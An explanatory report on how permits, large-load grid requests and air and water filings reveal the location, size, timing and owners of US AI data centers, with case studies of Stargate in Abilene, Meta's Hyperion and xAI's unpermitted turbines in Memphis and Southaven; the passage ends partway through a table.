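# Permits, grid connection requests and environmental filings as evidence of new AI clusters

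## What an AI cluster must ask permission for

An AI cluster is a large group of AI chips at one site, networked so that they can work on one job, such as training a language model. The largest clusters fill several warehouse-sized buildings and draw as much electricity as a city. Before a company in the United States can run such a site, it has to apply to several public bodies and utilities for things such as a zoning change, a grid connection and permission to run diesel generators. A filing is any document that the developer, or a firm acting for it, submits to get permission, power or money. The public, including rival developers, can read many of these filings, often well before the first chip arrives, so they are evidence of what a developer plans to build.

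Much of the public data on such sites comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks them through permits and satellite images. It counts "AI data centers", each defined as one or more buildings, usually less than 10 km apart, that share a hardware owner or an operator, whether or not a network connects them. One AI data center may therefore contain more than one cluster.

### Megawatts and chips

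Analysts measure these sites in megawatts (MW) because power is the scarce input. A standard Nvidia rack of 72 AI chips draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, and the supply of power largely decides where developers build. Megawatts are also a practical unit because substations, turbines and generators are rated in them, and none of the approvals described below concerns chips. A thousand megawatts, or one gigawatt (GW), would serve around a million US homes.

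Two power figures are easy to mix up. Facility power is the most electricity the whole site can draw, including cooling. IT power is the part that reaches the servers and network equipment. The ratio between them is the peak PUE (power usage effectiveness):

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

When no better evidence is available, Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the giant cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. Both power figures are capacities, and actual consumption typically averages 60 to 80% of capacity because machines are idle or need maintenance.

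Analysts compare sites that run different chips by converting each site's computing capacity into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. They divide the site's total operations per second on 8-bit numbers by 1.979 × 10¹⁵, the most that one H100 can perform.

OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, shows how the units relate. In March 2026, when two of its buildings were running, Epoch AI estimated that it had 206 MW of IT power and 288 MW of facility power, a ratio of 1.4. Its chips could perform about 5.04 × 10²⁰ operations per second, or 254,674 H100-equivalents. By late 2026 the estimate had risen to 824 MW of IT power and just over a million H100-equivalents. Comparing sites by megawatts alone would be misleading, because computing capacity also depends on the type of chip, which power filings do not show. In late 2026, Amazon's site in New Carlisle,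 Indiana, had more IT power than Abilene (1,037 MW) but less computing capacity (818,000 H100-equivalents).

### From land option to first power

No federal statute requires a permit specifically for data centers. Federal law applies to parts of a project, such as its generators or stormwater, and state or local agencies mostly administer those rules. Ungovr's legal reference page *United States* describes a generic twelve-step path, with several steps usually running at the same time. The order below is typical, but projects depart from it.

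A project often starts with an option, a paid right to buy a piece of land later, which the parties can keep private. When the buyer purchases the land, it records the deed with the county, where anyone can look it up. The Texas Tribune (2026) warned in a guide for residents that readers may learn little from the name on the deed, because the buyer is often a shell company. A shell company has no visible business and holds land or signs filings for an undisclosed owner.

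Next, if local zoning rules do not already allow a data center on the land, the developer applies to the city or county for a change. Large campuses typically need one, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Data center development* (2026). How much the public sees depends on the kind of decision. In Utah, a rezoning requires a public hearing, but a project that already fits the code goes through an administrative review, generally without a hearing, according to the Utah Legislature's *Overview of state and local approvals in Utah* (2026). Some sites leave no zoning file. Texas counties generally lack zoning power, and a recent West Virginia law forbids counties and municipalities from limiting the creation of data centers "in any way", according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* (2026).

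Around the same time, many developers ask for tax breaks. One common form is a tax abatement, in which a local government agrees to forgo part of a project's taxes, usually in return for commitments on investment and timing. In Texas, local officials may negotiate an abatement in private, but they must vote on it in public, and the state comptroller publishes the agreement. State sales-tax exemptions are harder to track. The comptroller lists the 147 projects that have qualified, but many appear under the name of a shell company, and state law keeps the value of each exemption secret.

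A big electricity user asks to connect to the grid by filing a large-load request with the local utility. In Texas, the grid operator, ERCOT, must also approve it. This filing bears most directly on a cluster's size, but outsiders often cannot read it. ERCOT, for example, keeps data on individual projects private and publishes totals. Utah's utility regulator, by contrast, reviews certain large-load contracts in a public docket, although a developer that arranges its own private generation may have little or no contact with the regulator.

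Nearly every data center keeps diesel generators for power cuts, and some also build gas turbines. Both pollute, so the developer applies for an air permit, usually from a state or local agency, as the EPA's *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers* explains. Agencies commonly post these files online, but public notice before approval varies by state. Utah allows at least 30 days of comment on a draft approval, while Texas can authorize backup generators under a "permit by rule" with no public participation. An on-site power plant may need further approval. In California, a plant above 50 MW needs either a certificate from the state energy commission or an exemption, according to Gravel2Gavel's *A Permitting Base Checklist for Data Centers and Power Plants*, compiled by a law firm.

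Water filings are scattered among utilities and state agencies. A site that buys water from an existing supplier may need only a service agreement. In Texas, a reader has to request that agreement from the utility, which may refuse to release it. A developer that wants its own water right in Utah must apply to the state, which gives public notice and allows 20 days for protests. Construction that disturbs an acre or more of ground also needs stormwater permit coverage under the Clean Water Act. In Utah, the builder gets this coverage by submitting a notice of intent, and the state does not separately announce the project.

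Local building and fire departments issue building permits, inspect the work and must approve it before anyone occupies the building. The public generally has no say at this stage, but many local governments put the documents in searchable databases. Texas also requires large construction projects to register with the state's licensing department, and the entries may list the owner, location and estimated cost.

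The last step is energising, when the utility or grid operator lets the site draw power. The date may never become public. ERCOT reports how many megawatts it has approved across Texas, and it merges any category that has fewer than five customers with others to protect customer data.

### Where, how much, when and for whom

A reader of any of these records wants to know where the cluster is, how large it will be, when it will run, and for whom.

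Location is the easiest thing to establish from these filings, because deeds, zoning applications and air permits all concern a particular piece of land, which even a shell company has to identify. Estimating a site's size takes more inference. An air permit lists at least the number of backup generators and the capacity of each, and developers often size the generators to carry the whole site. Epoch AI cautions that backup capacity is sometimes far below the site's peak demand, increasingly so at the largest sites, and it checks permits against cooling equipment visible from above.

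The dates in filings are only planned dates. According to a regulatory filing, the fourth building at Abilene was due by March 2026. When Epoch AI examined the site that month, the building looked complete in images but was probably still ramping up.

The fourth question is hardest because "for whom" can mean several parties. At Abilene, Crusoe develops the campus, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. A permit is most likely to name the developer or its shell company. Some permits don't name the user because developers apply before they have a tenant, as the AI Now Institute's *Transparency* points out in its advice to local governments. Even with press reports and company statements to draw on, Epoch AI's database lists a chip owner for 86 of 96 sites and a user for only 71, and it marks each name as confident, likely or speculative.

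### Five states of a project

Announcements and news stories often run together five states that different evidence supports.

| State | What has happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | The developer has applied for power, zoning or a permit | Applications, large-load requests |
| Permitted | The responsible bodies have approved | Issued permits, council votes |
| Built | The buildings and their equipment stand | Final inspections, satellite images |
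| Energised | The site can draw power from the grid or its own plant | Approval to energise, measured demand |
| Used for training | A developer trains AI models on the chips | Company statements; no routine filing |

In Texas, far more load has been requested (the first state) than is operating (the fourth). Large-load requests to ERCOT totaled 445.8 GW in April 2026, according to *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*, an article in the trade publication Data Center Frontier. Applicants had submitted no engineering studies for 321 GW of that. ERCOT had observed 5.9 GW in operation, or 1.3% of the total. These figures include other large users, though data centers make up roughly 90% of the requests. Some of the remaining 98.7% is still waiting in the queue. Much of it is probably ghost demand, meaning requests for sites that will never be built or that duplicate requests made elsewhere.

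The word "permitted" can also mislead, because no single approval covers a whole project. A site may have its air permit but no grid connection, and even a finished data center may lack power. GIJN's *Techniques for Investigating Data Centers* recounts how Bloomberg reporters found two completed data centers in Santa Clara, California, that were empty because the city's utility could not supply them.

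Large loads can also draw much less power than they are approved to draw. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (March 2026) reports that ERCOT had approved 9,042 MW of large loads to energise, while the individual loads' peak demands over a month added up to 3,883 MW.

Filings help least in determining whether an energised site is used for training. A developer can use the same chips to run experiments, train a model or serve one to customers, and the site needs the same land, generators and grid connection in each case.

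### Who reads the filings

Local reporters were among the first to routinely use permits and other filings as evidence of new AI clusters. Evan Simon of the news outlet Floodlight told GIJN that he relies heavily on records requests to get letters between agencies and a project's builders. When an unfamiliar firm asks for a large zoning change, reporters also look it up in company registries.

Environmental groups and their lawyers mainly read air permits. CleanTechnica's *EPA Proposes Air Pollution Exemption “Deal” for Data Centers* (2026) reports that the Sierra Club counted 10,500 diesel generators at data centers in Northern Virginia, with a combined capacity of nearly 27 GW. Reading these permits can lead to lawsuits. The law firm Clark Hill notes at least one citizen suit under the Clean Air Act against a data center operator over turbines that the operator had treated as temporary.

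Analysts read the same files for capacity and dates. Cleanview, a firm that sells data on energy projects, went through hundreds of state permit files to build a list of more than 500 planned data centers. Its *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes finding 312 pages on Stargate in a Texas permit database, under the name Longhorn Data Center. Epoch AI publishes its estimates for free. It bases its figure for cooling and power overhead partly on one published by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers.

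Rival AI developers have commercial reasons to study these records, and the information appears to be valuable to them. Companies tell Texas officials that they must withhold details to keep a competitive edge, and developers elsewhere argue that openness can tip off competitors. Companies also use secrecy agreements with local governments to keep such details from rivals.

A rival may also want to check a promise. Suppose two developers each agree to build no cluster above a certain size for the next two years. Either could break the agreement long before a new model revealed it, and filings might give earlier warning. The sites covered in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of facility power. Land and zoning records usually come before construction starts. Developers have to report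 size and dates in filings, so a rival can at least compare a promise about either with those filings. If the promise were instead to train no model above a certain scale, the rival would have to look beyond permits for evidence of the fifth state.

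## Air permits for turbines and backup generators

Nearly every large data center in the United States needs an air permit under the Clean Air Act, if only for its backup generators. The type of permit usually depends on the site's engines, according to ALL4 (2026), an environmental consultancy. A site that makes its own electricity, as xAI's in Memphis does, also has gas turbines or gas engines, which can burn far more fuel than backup generators because they may run all year.

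In Texas, Simon (2026) went through the air permits and counted at least 38 data centers with permits for on-site power since 2024, and more than 2,100 diesel generators (*This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build*, in the version carried by the television station KEYT). Virginia's state regulator has issued permits for 5,447 generators in Loudoun County alone, with a total capacity of over 13.6 GW, according to The BayNet. That averages about 2.5 MW per generator, which is useful for estimating capacity when a document gives the number of engines but not their ratings.

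### Minor and major sources

The owner has to get the permit before building the source, under a program called New Source Review. The kind of permit depends on the site's potential to emit, which is the most pollution it could release in a year under its legal limits. For a single engine:

potential to emit = power × emissions per kilowatt-hour × hours per year

A turbine with no limit on its hours counts as running for all 8,760 hours of the year. For emergency generators, EPA guidance from 1995 suggests a default of 500 hours. In that time, a 3 MW diesel engine that just meets the federal "Tier 2" standard of 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides and unburned hydrocarbons per kilowatt-hour could emit 9.6 metric tons (10.6 US tons) of these pollutants.

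A site is a major source if its potential to emit any one pollutant reaches a threshold. For a federal operating permit (Title V), the threshold is 100 tons a year for the common pollutants, or less in areas with bad air, and regulators add up emissions from the whole campus. For a construction permit in an area that meets federal air standards, the Clean Air Act sets the threshold at 250 tons for most kinds of source and 100 tons for a list of industries. In an area that fails a standard, the threshold is at most 100 tons, and it drops to 10 where smog is worst.

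Ten of the Tier 2 engines described above would together emit more than 100 tons of nitrogen oxides. About 90 engines would be needed to reach that total if they met the newer Tier 4 standard of 0.67 grams per kilowatt-hour. A site's tonnage is therefore a poor measure of its megawatts unless the reader also knows the emission rate of its engines.

A developer can also stay below a threshold by accepting an enforceable limit on hours, fuel or emissions. Gibson Dunn's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource for Data Centers* explains that such a site is sometimes called a "synthetic minor source". With a limit of 100 hours a year, a site could have 47 of the Tier 2 engines and still count as a minor source. Some applications do fall just below the threshold.

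People can disagree about which equipment to count in a site's total emissions. Hyperion, Meta's site in Richland Parish, Louisiana, has a minor permit. The Sierra Club argues that the site's emissions would exceed 100 tons if the state counted its emergency generators along with its gas boilers, according to 10/12 Industry Report's *Sierra Club*. Meta responds that the generators are only for emergencies.

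A new major source must install strong pollution controls. If the local air meets federal standards, the law requires the "best available control technology", which means the deepest cut in emissions that the regulator considers achievable after weighing cost and energy use. If the air fails a standard, the source must match the lowest emission rate that similar sources achieve, largely regardless of cost, and obtain reductions elsewhere to offset its own pollution.

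States can demand controls at minor sources too. Since July 2026, Virginia has expected new applications for diesel generators at data centers to include catalysts and particulate filters, according to the Virginia Department of Environmental Quality's web page *Issued Air Permits for Data Centers* (2026). Developers filed 19 applications before the deadline, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Data centers raced to beat Virginia's new clean air law*. Such a burst of filings is better evidence of a rule change than of when construction will start.

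### Public notice, and the permit before construction

Current federal rules call for public notice and 30 days of comment on both major and minor permits. The permitting agency must let the public inspect its analysis and the owner's information, and the notice typically includes the facility's name and address, according to EPA's *Minor New Source Review Program Air Permitting Public Participation Requirements* (2026). Practice is less consistent, with the Texas permits by rule as one exception. In *A Secret Coal Plant in the DC Suburbs*, Sierra Club complains of "almost no public notice or comment" on generators in Virginia.

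Public notice may become even rarer. In July 2026 the EPA proposed letting each state decide whether minor sources need public notice, and by the end of August it was finalizing the rule, according to S&P Global. A rival developer would then lose an early warning in states that drop the requirement, although it could still search the permits that agencies post online.

Permit applications have also helped readers date projects, because a developer needed a permit before it could build much. The EPA is relaxing that requirement. Its September 2025 guidance allows a company to put up a building shell, but not install the polluting equipment, while it waits for the permit, according to the lawyers Nasi and Wussow in *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource Hub for Data Center Developers* (2026). A May 2026 proposal would allow more work on structures that emit nothing, according to the SBA Office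 of Advocacy's *EPA Proposes Revisions to New Source Review Permit Regulations* (2026). As a result, satellite images may increasingly show a building before anyone can find its air permit.

### What an application contains

Forms vary by state, but an application for a large site usually has most of the following.

| Item | Question it helps answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Street address or coordinates | Where | One campus may have several permits |
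| Site plan and number of buildings | Where, how much | Plans change |
| Number, model and rating of engines | How much | Spare engines, later phases |
| Limits on hours, fuel or emissions | How much; backup or main power | A limit is a maximum, not a forecast |
| Filing date and any schedule | When | Dates are only planned |
| Applicant and contact people | For whom | The applicant may be a shell company |

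Virginia DEQ's public list gives the site name, county and issue date of each data center permit, so these details are available without opening an application. Nearly all the entries are minor-source permits, and two are Title V permits. Some names are more informative than others. Amazon's permits include the company's name and its codes for individual buildings, while a permit in Prince William County belongs to "Nova Mango Farms LLC".

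### From engines to megawatts

Backup capacity is the number of generators multiplied by the rating of each. In March 2023 Vantage Data Centers applied to install forty emergency generators of 2,750 kilowatts each at its site on Glenn Drive in Sterling, Virginia, according to Virginia DEQ (2026):

40 × 2.75 MW = 110 MW

That rating is for electrical output, but some forms give the engine's mechanical power in horsepower instead. One horsepower is 0.746 kilowatts, and the generator loses a few percent of that converting it to electricity.

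These engines could carry a load of 110 MW only if all of them ran at full output. Operators install spares, so backup capacity at an ordinary data center tends to overstate peak demand. Virginia's regulator describes two to three levels of redundancy at data centers, according to Blue Virginia's *VA DEQ pollution from data centers currently makes up a very small but growing percentage* (2026). If one engine in five were a spare, the Sterling generators would support 88 MW.

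### The Abilene application

The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) has posted an application dated January 23, 2025, for the Stargate site in Abilene. The applicant is Abilene DC I, LLC, and the site's name is Longhorn Data Center. TCEQ (2025) lists the following equipment, along with 18 diesel storage tanks.

| Equipment | Number | Rating of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caterpillar C175 diesel generator | 6 | 3 MW | 18 MW |
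| Caterpillar 3516 diesel generator | 9 | 2 MW | 18 MW |
| Caterpillar 3516 diesel generator | 3 | 2.5 MW | 7.5 MW |
| Titan 350 gas turbine | 5 | Not given | – |
| GE LM2500 gas turbine | 5 | Not given | – |

The diesel generators total 43.5 MW. The equipment list gives only the model for the turbines, but a later TCEQ filing lists the GE turbines at 34.1 MW each, or 170.5 MW together. Cleanview reports 360 MW of finished on-site capacity in January 2026. Subtracting the GE turbines leaves about 38 MW for each Titan.

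Reporters noticed that the permit had the same address as a known project of the developer Crusoe, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Natural gas plant planned for Stargate AI data center campus*. A later filing gives the site's coordinates to five decimal places, which is precise to about a meter.

The forms are much less helpful on dates. Some date fields for the diesel generators hold only codes such as "2017+", which help determine which emission rules apply. The filing date is more informative. By Cleanview's timeline, Crusoe finished the 360 MW about a year after it applied.

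A reader could find out who was behind Abilene DC I by following the site's reference number, RN112029061, to later documents. One transfers the permit to the Abilene Data Center Campus Master Association. Its covering letter, by the consultant Meszaros (2025) in *Transfer of Ownership of Longhorn Data Center*, lists two people at Crusoe as recipients of copies. Crusoe also applied in its own name to add generating equipment. These names lead to the developer, but a reader would need other evidence to connect the site with OpenAI.

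The January 2025 document is an application for a Title V operating permit, which is mainly for major sources. The Texas Tribune reports that the developers had already secured minor permits to build the turbines and generators. A site can count as a major source for operation but not for construction because the thresholds differ. A site that could emit 150 tons of a pollutant, for instance, would be above the 100-ton threshold for operation but below the usual 250-ton threshold for construction.

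Crusoe's application for more equipment goes through the major-source process. TCEQ's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application* lists emissions of 760 tons of nitrogen oxides and 870 tons of carbon monoxide a year, even with catalysts to reduce them. Someone who read only the January 2025 application would miss this expansion and undercount the diesel generators, since that application lists 18 and the minor permits cover 62.

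### Why backup capacity misleads at the largest sites

Epoch AI compared six sources on Abilene, whose figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and chose 147 MW as its estimate. The 43.5 MW of diesel generators in the January 2025 application could power less than a third of one building. If all 62 permitted generators were 3 MW machines, the largest size in that application, they would supply 186 MW, while the site's estimated IT power alone was 824 MW by late 2026.

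The gap at Hyperion is wider. In July 2025 Louisiana approved 31 emergency generators there, under the name Laidley LLC, according to News From The States. At 3 MW each, they would come to 93 MW. Meta plans 5 GW of IT capacity on the campus, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*. That is more than fifty times the backup capacity in the permit. Some of the difference may be because a developer can seek permits for later buildings separately.

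One possible reason for such low numbers is that gas turbines on the site can do the same job as diesel generators. Another is that a training cluster can save its progress at intervals and resume after an outage, so its owner may back up only the cooling, storage and network equipment.

Another company may own the power plant and apply for its permit separately. Hyperion's application leaves out the emissions of ten gas turbines that the utility Entergy is building to supply the site. Near Abilene, the power company VoltaGrid has applied in its own name to run engines for "a nearby data center", according to TCEQ. A search under the data center owner's name would probably miss that filing, although it gives an address.

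At the largest sites, backup capacity, minus an allowance for spares, is best treated as a rough lower bound on facility power. A permit for 300 MW of generators is good evidence that a developer is planning a large site, but one for 50 MW is very weak evidence that the site will be small, so a rival couldn't rely on it to check a developer's promise to stay under a limit.

### Backup or main power

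Limits on running time help distinguish emergency equipment from a main power source. Federal rules let emergency engines run for as long as an emergency lasts but only 100 hours a year otherwise, according to Sidley's *EPA Clarifies Rules for Backup Generator Use* (2025). EPA (2025) confirmed that certain engines may run up to 50 hours a year to supply power in non-emergency conditions.

Regulators can broaden what counts as an emergency. In spring and summer 2026, the US Department of Energy issued orders that let grid operators require data centers to run their backup generators as a last resort during heat waves. The EPA treats hours run under those orders as emergency operation, so they don't count toward the 50-hour limit.

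The Abilene turbines have a permit for continuous use. Crusoe told Floodlight that they would only provide backup, but its application described "primary and backup power", according to Data Center Dynamics. The emission limits also suggest that the application covered near-constant use. Together, the turbines and diesel generators are allowed to emit 1.6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. A gas turbine of this type emits roughly 0.55 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so 360 MW running all year would produce about 1.7 million tons.

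That calculation gives the most the turbines may do, but it doesn't show whether they run. A thermal image that Floodlight captured in late March 2026 shows at least one of them operating. A later application would, if approved, let the five GE turbines burn diesel for up to 200 hours in any 12 months. The low cap suggests that gas is their normal fuel and diesel the backup.

Some permits limit fuel instead of hours. Blue Virginia describes an Amazon permit that allows 173 generators to burn up to ten million gallons of diesel a year in total, or about 57,800 gallons each. A 2.5 MW diesel engine uses roughly 180 gallons an hour at full load, so if these are typical machines, each could run for around 320 hours a year. That is far more than routine testing needs but far less than a main power source would run.

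Virginia now expects most backup generators at data centers to have permits as "non-emergency" units, according to Trinity Consultants' *Virginia DEQ Initiate the Process to Revise Presumptive BACT*. An analyst who took "non-emergency" to mean main power would be wrong about most new sites there, so the limits in a permit are becoming more useful than its label.

### Cooling water

Cooling equipment is another guide to size, because almost all the electricity that a data center uses turns into heat. A permit document for Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, gives the capacity of its cooling system as 144,480 gallons per minute. By industry convention, three gallons per minute correspond to one cooling-tower ton, which is 4,396 watts of heat:

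144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 MW

Epoch AI got almost the same answer, 210.5 MW, from an aerial image that shows seven cooling towers with two fans each. The close match is encouraging, but this is one of only two cases in which Epoch AI could compare its cooling model with a known capacity. The estimate also falls between the IT power and the facility power, because power supplies and lighting also give off heat.

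The 144,480 gallons circulate between the building and the towers, and the site doesn't draw that much from the city. Removing 212 MW of heat by evaporation takes about 1,400 gallons per minute, or 1% of the flow. The towers also have to drain some water because evaporation leaves minerals behind. If the operator lets the minerals reach five times their original concentration, the towers drain one gallon for every four that evaporate.

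In this example, a water supply agreement would therefore show a peak of about 1,750 gallons per minute, and a wastewater permit about 350. Applying the conversion above to either number would greatly underestimate the site's size. Low water use doesn't rule out a large site, since some of the biggest ones, including Abilene, use air-cooled chillers.

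## xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

Elon Musk's company xAI ran two of the largest AI clusters in the United States on gas turbines that had no air permits. Residents, reporters and lawyers fought over the turbines in public, so outsiders can now compare what stood on each site on a given date with what its owner had filed by then. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI, but the main lawsuit over the turbines is still under the older name.

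The first cluster, Colossus 1, occupies a former factory in southwest Memphis, Tennessee. Colossus 2 is also in Memphis, but xAI put its turbines about a mile away, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The Shelby County Health Department handles air permits in Memphis, and the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) does so in Southaven. Someone who searched only Tennessee's files would therefore miss Colossus 2's turbines.

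### Memphis: 35 turbines, then a permit for 15

xAI announced Colossus 1 in June 2024. By June 12 it had at least 16 turbines there, with a capacity of 105 MW, according to a letter to Musk from House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2026). The letter is hostile to the company, but its footnotes trace most of the counts to court exhibits, permit files and lawyers' correspondence.

The county required no permit for the turbines, and the local press was reporting this by August 10, about two months later. The claimed exemption covered equipment that stays in one place for no more than 364 days. House Energy and Commerce Democrats complain that the county never made clear which legal provision it was applying. Because an exempt turbine needs no application, outsiders had no file showing how many turbines there were or how large they were.

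CTC Property LLC, an xAI affiliate, made the first filing on January 3, 2025, almost seven months after those 16 turbines were in place. It applied for a permit for 15 turbines, six of which appeared to be running already. In April the Southern Environmental Law Center, a group of environmental lawyers, released aerial photographs that showed 35 turbines.

On July 2, 2025, the county issued the permit for 15 turbines totaling 247 MW, or about 16.5 MW each. Images from around that date showed 24 turbines on the site, so at least nine had no permit. By then, 385 days had passed since June 12, 2024. That is longer than the exemption allowed, although xAI may have swapped individual machines.

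Pollution limits may explain why there were 15 turbines better than the cluster's need for power does. CTC's consultant calculated that 15 turbines would emit 9.5 tons of formaldehyde a year, according to the NAACP's *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026), sent to xAI that February. A site becomes a major source at 10 tons a year of any one toxic pollutant, and at about 0.63 tons per turbine, a sixteenth would have exceeded that threshold. A rival who read the turbines' 247 MW as the cluster's demand could therefore have been wrong. The Tennessee Valley Authority was also powering the site by the end of that summer.

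### Southaven: from 3 turbines to 69

In July 2025 MZX Tech LLC bought 2875 Stanton Road South in Southaven. MZX Tech is registered in Wyoming and wholly owned by xAI, according to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026). The deed and the air permit application are in MZX Tech's name, but the application still showed a link to xAI because it named an xAI employee as the responsible official.

On July 25 xAI's vice president of operations, Brent Mayo, told MDEQ by email that the company would seek a permit for a permanent power plant and run portable turbines until it got one. MDEQ agreed four days later in a two-paragraph letter. It called the portable turbines exempt as long as each stayed on its trailer and xAI intended to keep it there for less than 12 months. xAI had not told the agency how many turbines it would bring or how large they were, and the letter set no maximum.

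The first three turbines were on the site by August 1. On August 18 xAI's consultant told MDEQ that the plan was for 16. There were 18 on the site by August 29, but on September 6 the consultant still gave the planned number as 17, correcting it to 18 on September 10. Nine more turbines in December brought the total to 27.

The emails also give the turbines' models and ratings, which nobody can read off a photograph. The NAACP used them to work out the capacity of the 27 machines:

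14 × 13 MW + 1 × 25 MW + 4 × 22 MW + 8 × 25 MW = 495 MW

The 14 smallest machines are the same model as the 15 in the Memphis permit, which rates them at 16.5 MW each. The consultant also used that figure in September, along with 35 MW for the single machine that the NAACP counts at 25 MW. With those ratings and 25 MW for each of the other 12, the total would be 566 MW. The estimate could therefore be off by about 14% even with every model identified.

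Growth was fastest in spring 2026. Satellite images show 27 turbines on April 7 and 33 on April 14, according to the NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The Memphis Flyer, citing MDEQ emails, reports 46 in May. xAI's court filings show 57 by May 9, so the count of 46 was out of date by then at the latest. The filings show three more turbines in June. House Energy and Commerce Democrats put the capacity of all 60 at 1,445 MW or more, based on what the company told the court.

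By July 30 there were 69 turbines, according to the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* with MZX Tech, which sets a retirement date for each. *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* (Rozier, 2026) reports that most have to stop by April 2027 and the last by July 14, 2027. MDEQ let 13 of them run beyond the original 12-month limit on which their exemption depended, three by as much as five months, because supply problems had delayed the permanent turbines. By the end of August xAI had shut off 11 turbines, according to SuperTalk Mississippi's *SpaceXAI shuts off 11 temporary turbines powering Southaven data center* (2026), which would leave 58 if it added none.

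### A permit for 41 other turbines

While these turbines ran, MZX Tech sought a permit for a different set at the same address. It applied on August 22, 2025, and revised the application in January 2026. MDEQ published a draft permit for comment on January 16, held a hearing in February and approved the permit in March. The permit authorizes 41 permanent turbines totaling 1.2 GW.

The permit for 41 turbines does not cover any of the temporary ones. In March 2026 the site had 27 turbines, and none of those running had a permit. A reader who compared only the 27 turbines on site with the 41 permitted would have wrongly concluded that xAI was well within its permit.

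The emissions figures also show that the temporary and permanent turbines are different machines. The NAACP puts the 27 temporary turbines' potential to emit at 1,733 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, while MZX Tech's own study gives almost 425 tons for the permanent plant. Per megawatt of capacity, the temporary turbines could emit about ten times as much.

In April the NAACP (2026) and two other groups appealed the permit. The state's permit board heard testimony on November 9 and 10 and upheld the permit, according to *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* (Ireland, 2026). The Daily Memphian's *Mississippi regulator affirms SpaceXAI turbine permits* says the regulator ruled in favor of itself. The decision has no bearing on whether the temporary turbines needed permits.

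xAI also fell behind on water permits as it expanded. It plans a third data center, in Southaven itself, and Mississippi alleges that the company began building its data center facilities there without the water permits it needed. The company told investors about possible fines of up to $6.1 million about two weeks before the state released details, according to Daily Press' *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges* (2026). In that case a financial disclosure reached the public before the regulator's file did.

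### "Mobile" and "temporary"

Mississippi's permit rules for stationary sources of air pollution exclude "mobile sources" but don't define the term. The dispute is about whether a power plant on trailers counts as one.

xAI's position is that it does. Each turbine sits on a trailer and is due to leave within a year, so the company regards it as a temporary mobile unit, as Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* summarizes the argument. Federal law does treat some portable engines as "nonroad engines", which don't need the permits that stationary sources need. xAI could also point out that it had asked the state regulator beforehand and had the answer in writing.

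Opponents argue that the turbines don't qualify as mobile sources, which federal regulations define as motor vehicles, nonroad vehicles or nonroad engines. The turbines aren't vehicles, so they could only qualify as nonroad engines. But an engine cannot count as a nonroad engine if it falls under the federal performance standards for stationary equipment. Those standards apply to gas turbines that can burn at least 10 million British thermal units of fuel an hour, equal to about 2.9 MW of heat, and every turbine in Southaven is far above that. Under the standards, a turbine can be mounted on a vehicle "for portability" and still count as stationary.

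The NAACP points out that none of the fifteen exclusions depends on how long a source stays. Mississippi's rules provide a type of permit for facilities that will be at a site only temporarily. The NAACP's lawyers also doubt that these turbines are temporary in any ordinary sense. The smallest model is almost 100 feet long and weighs over 200,000 pounds, and xAI set the turbines on concrete pads and connected them to gas pipes, water lines and transformers.

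In January 2026 the EPA updated its performance standards for turbines, writing in the rule that it had historically regulated even portable turbines as stationary sources. It added that exempting them could leave some with no emission standards. Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* describes this as a ruling that such turbines need permits before they run. Earthjustice represents the NAACP, and its description makes the rule sound newer than it was. The old standards already included the sentence about mounting a turbine on a vehicle, so the update mainly removed the excuse that the EPA's view was unclear.

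The rule had little practical effect. Thermal drone footage by Evan Simon of Floodlight shows turbines running in Southaven almost two weeks after the rule, and over the next six months their number rose from 27 to 69. MDEQ maintained the position in its letter. In May, when Mississippi Today asked about the growing fleet, the agency said xAI did not have to notify it of additional "temporary-mobile" turbines.

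### The lawsuit

The Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue a polluter, usually after 60 days' notice. The NAACP gave notice on February 13, 2026, and sued xAI and MZX Tech on April 14. In May it asked the court to stop the turbines while the case was pending. In June xAI and the federal government each moved to dismiss the case. The Department of Justice's *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* argued that the suit threatened both AI innovation and national security, because the military uses Grok.

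The court refused the government's request on October 19 and xAI's on October 30. Judge Debra M. Brown accepted that the state had "fairly notified" xAI of its view, but held that this view did not bind the court and that the plant is not a mobile source (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The case now goes forward, and Brown has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law, but the company has lost its main argument that it needs no permit.

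The NAACP is asking for penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. One violation lasting a full year would bring a penalty of up to about $45 million, while SuperTalk Mississippi puts the cost of the Southaven data center at $20 billion. Even several such penalties would be small compared with the value of starting a cluster months earlier, so other developers may decide that running turbines before applying for permits is worth the risk.

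### How outsiders counted the turbines

For each count, the table shows how many turbines were on site, how many had a permit, and how long it took outsiders to learn of them.

| Place and date | On site | With a permit | What revealed them | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memphis, June 12, 2024 | 16 | 0 | Local press, by August 10 | About 2 months |
| Memphis, April 2025 | 35 | 0 | Aerial photographs | Unknown |
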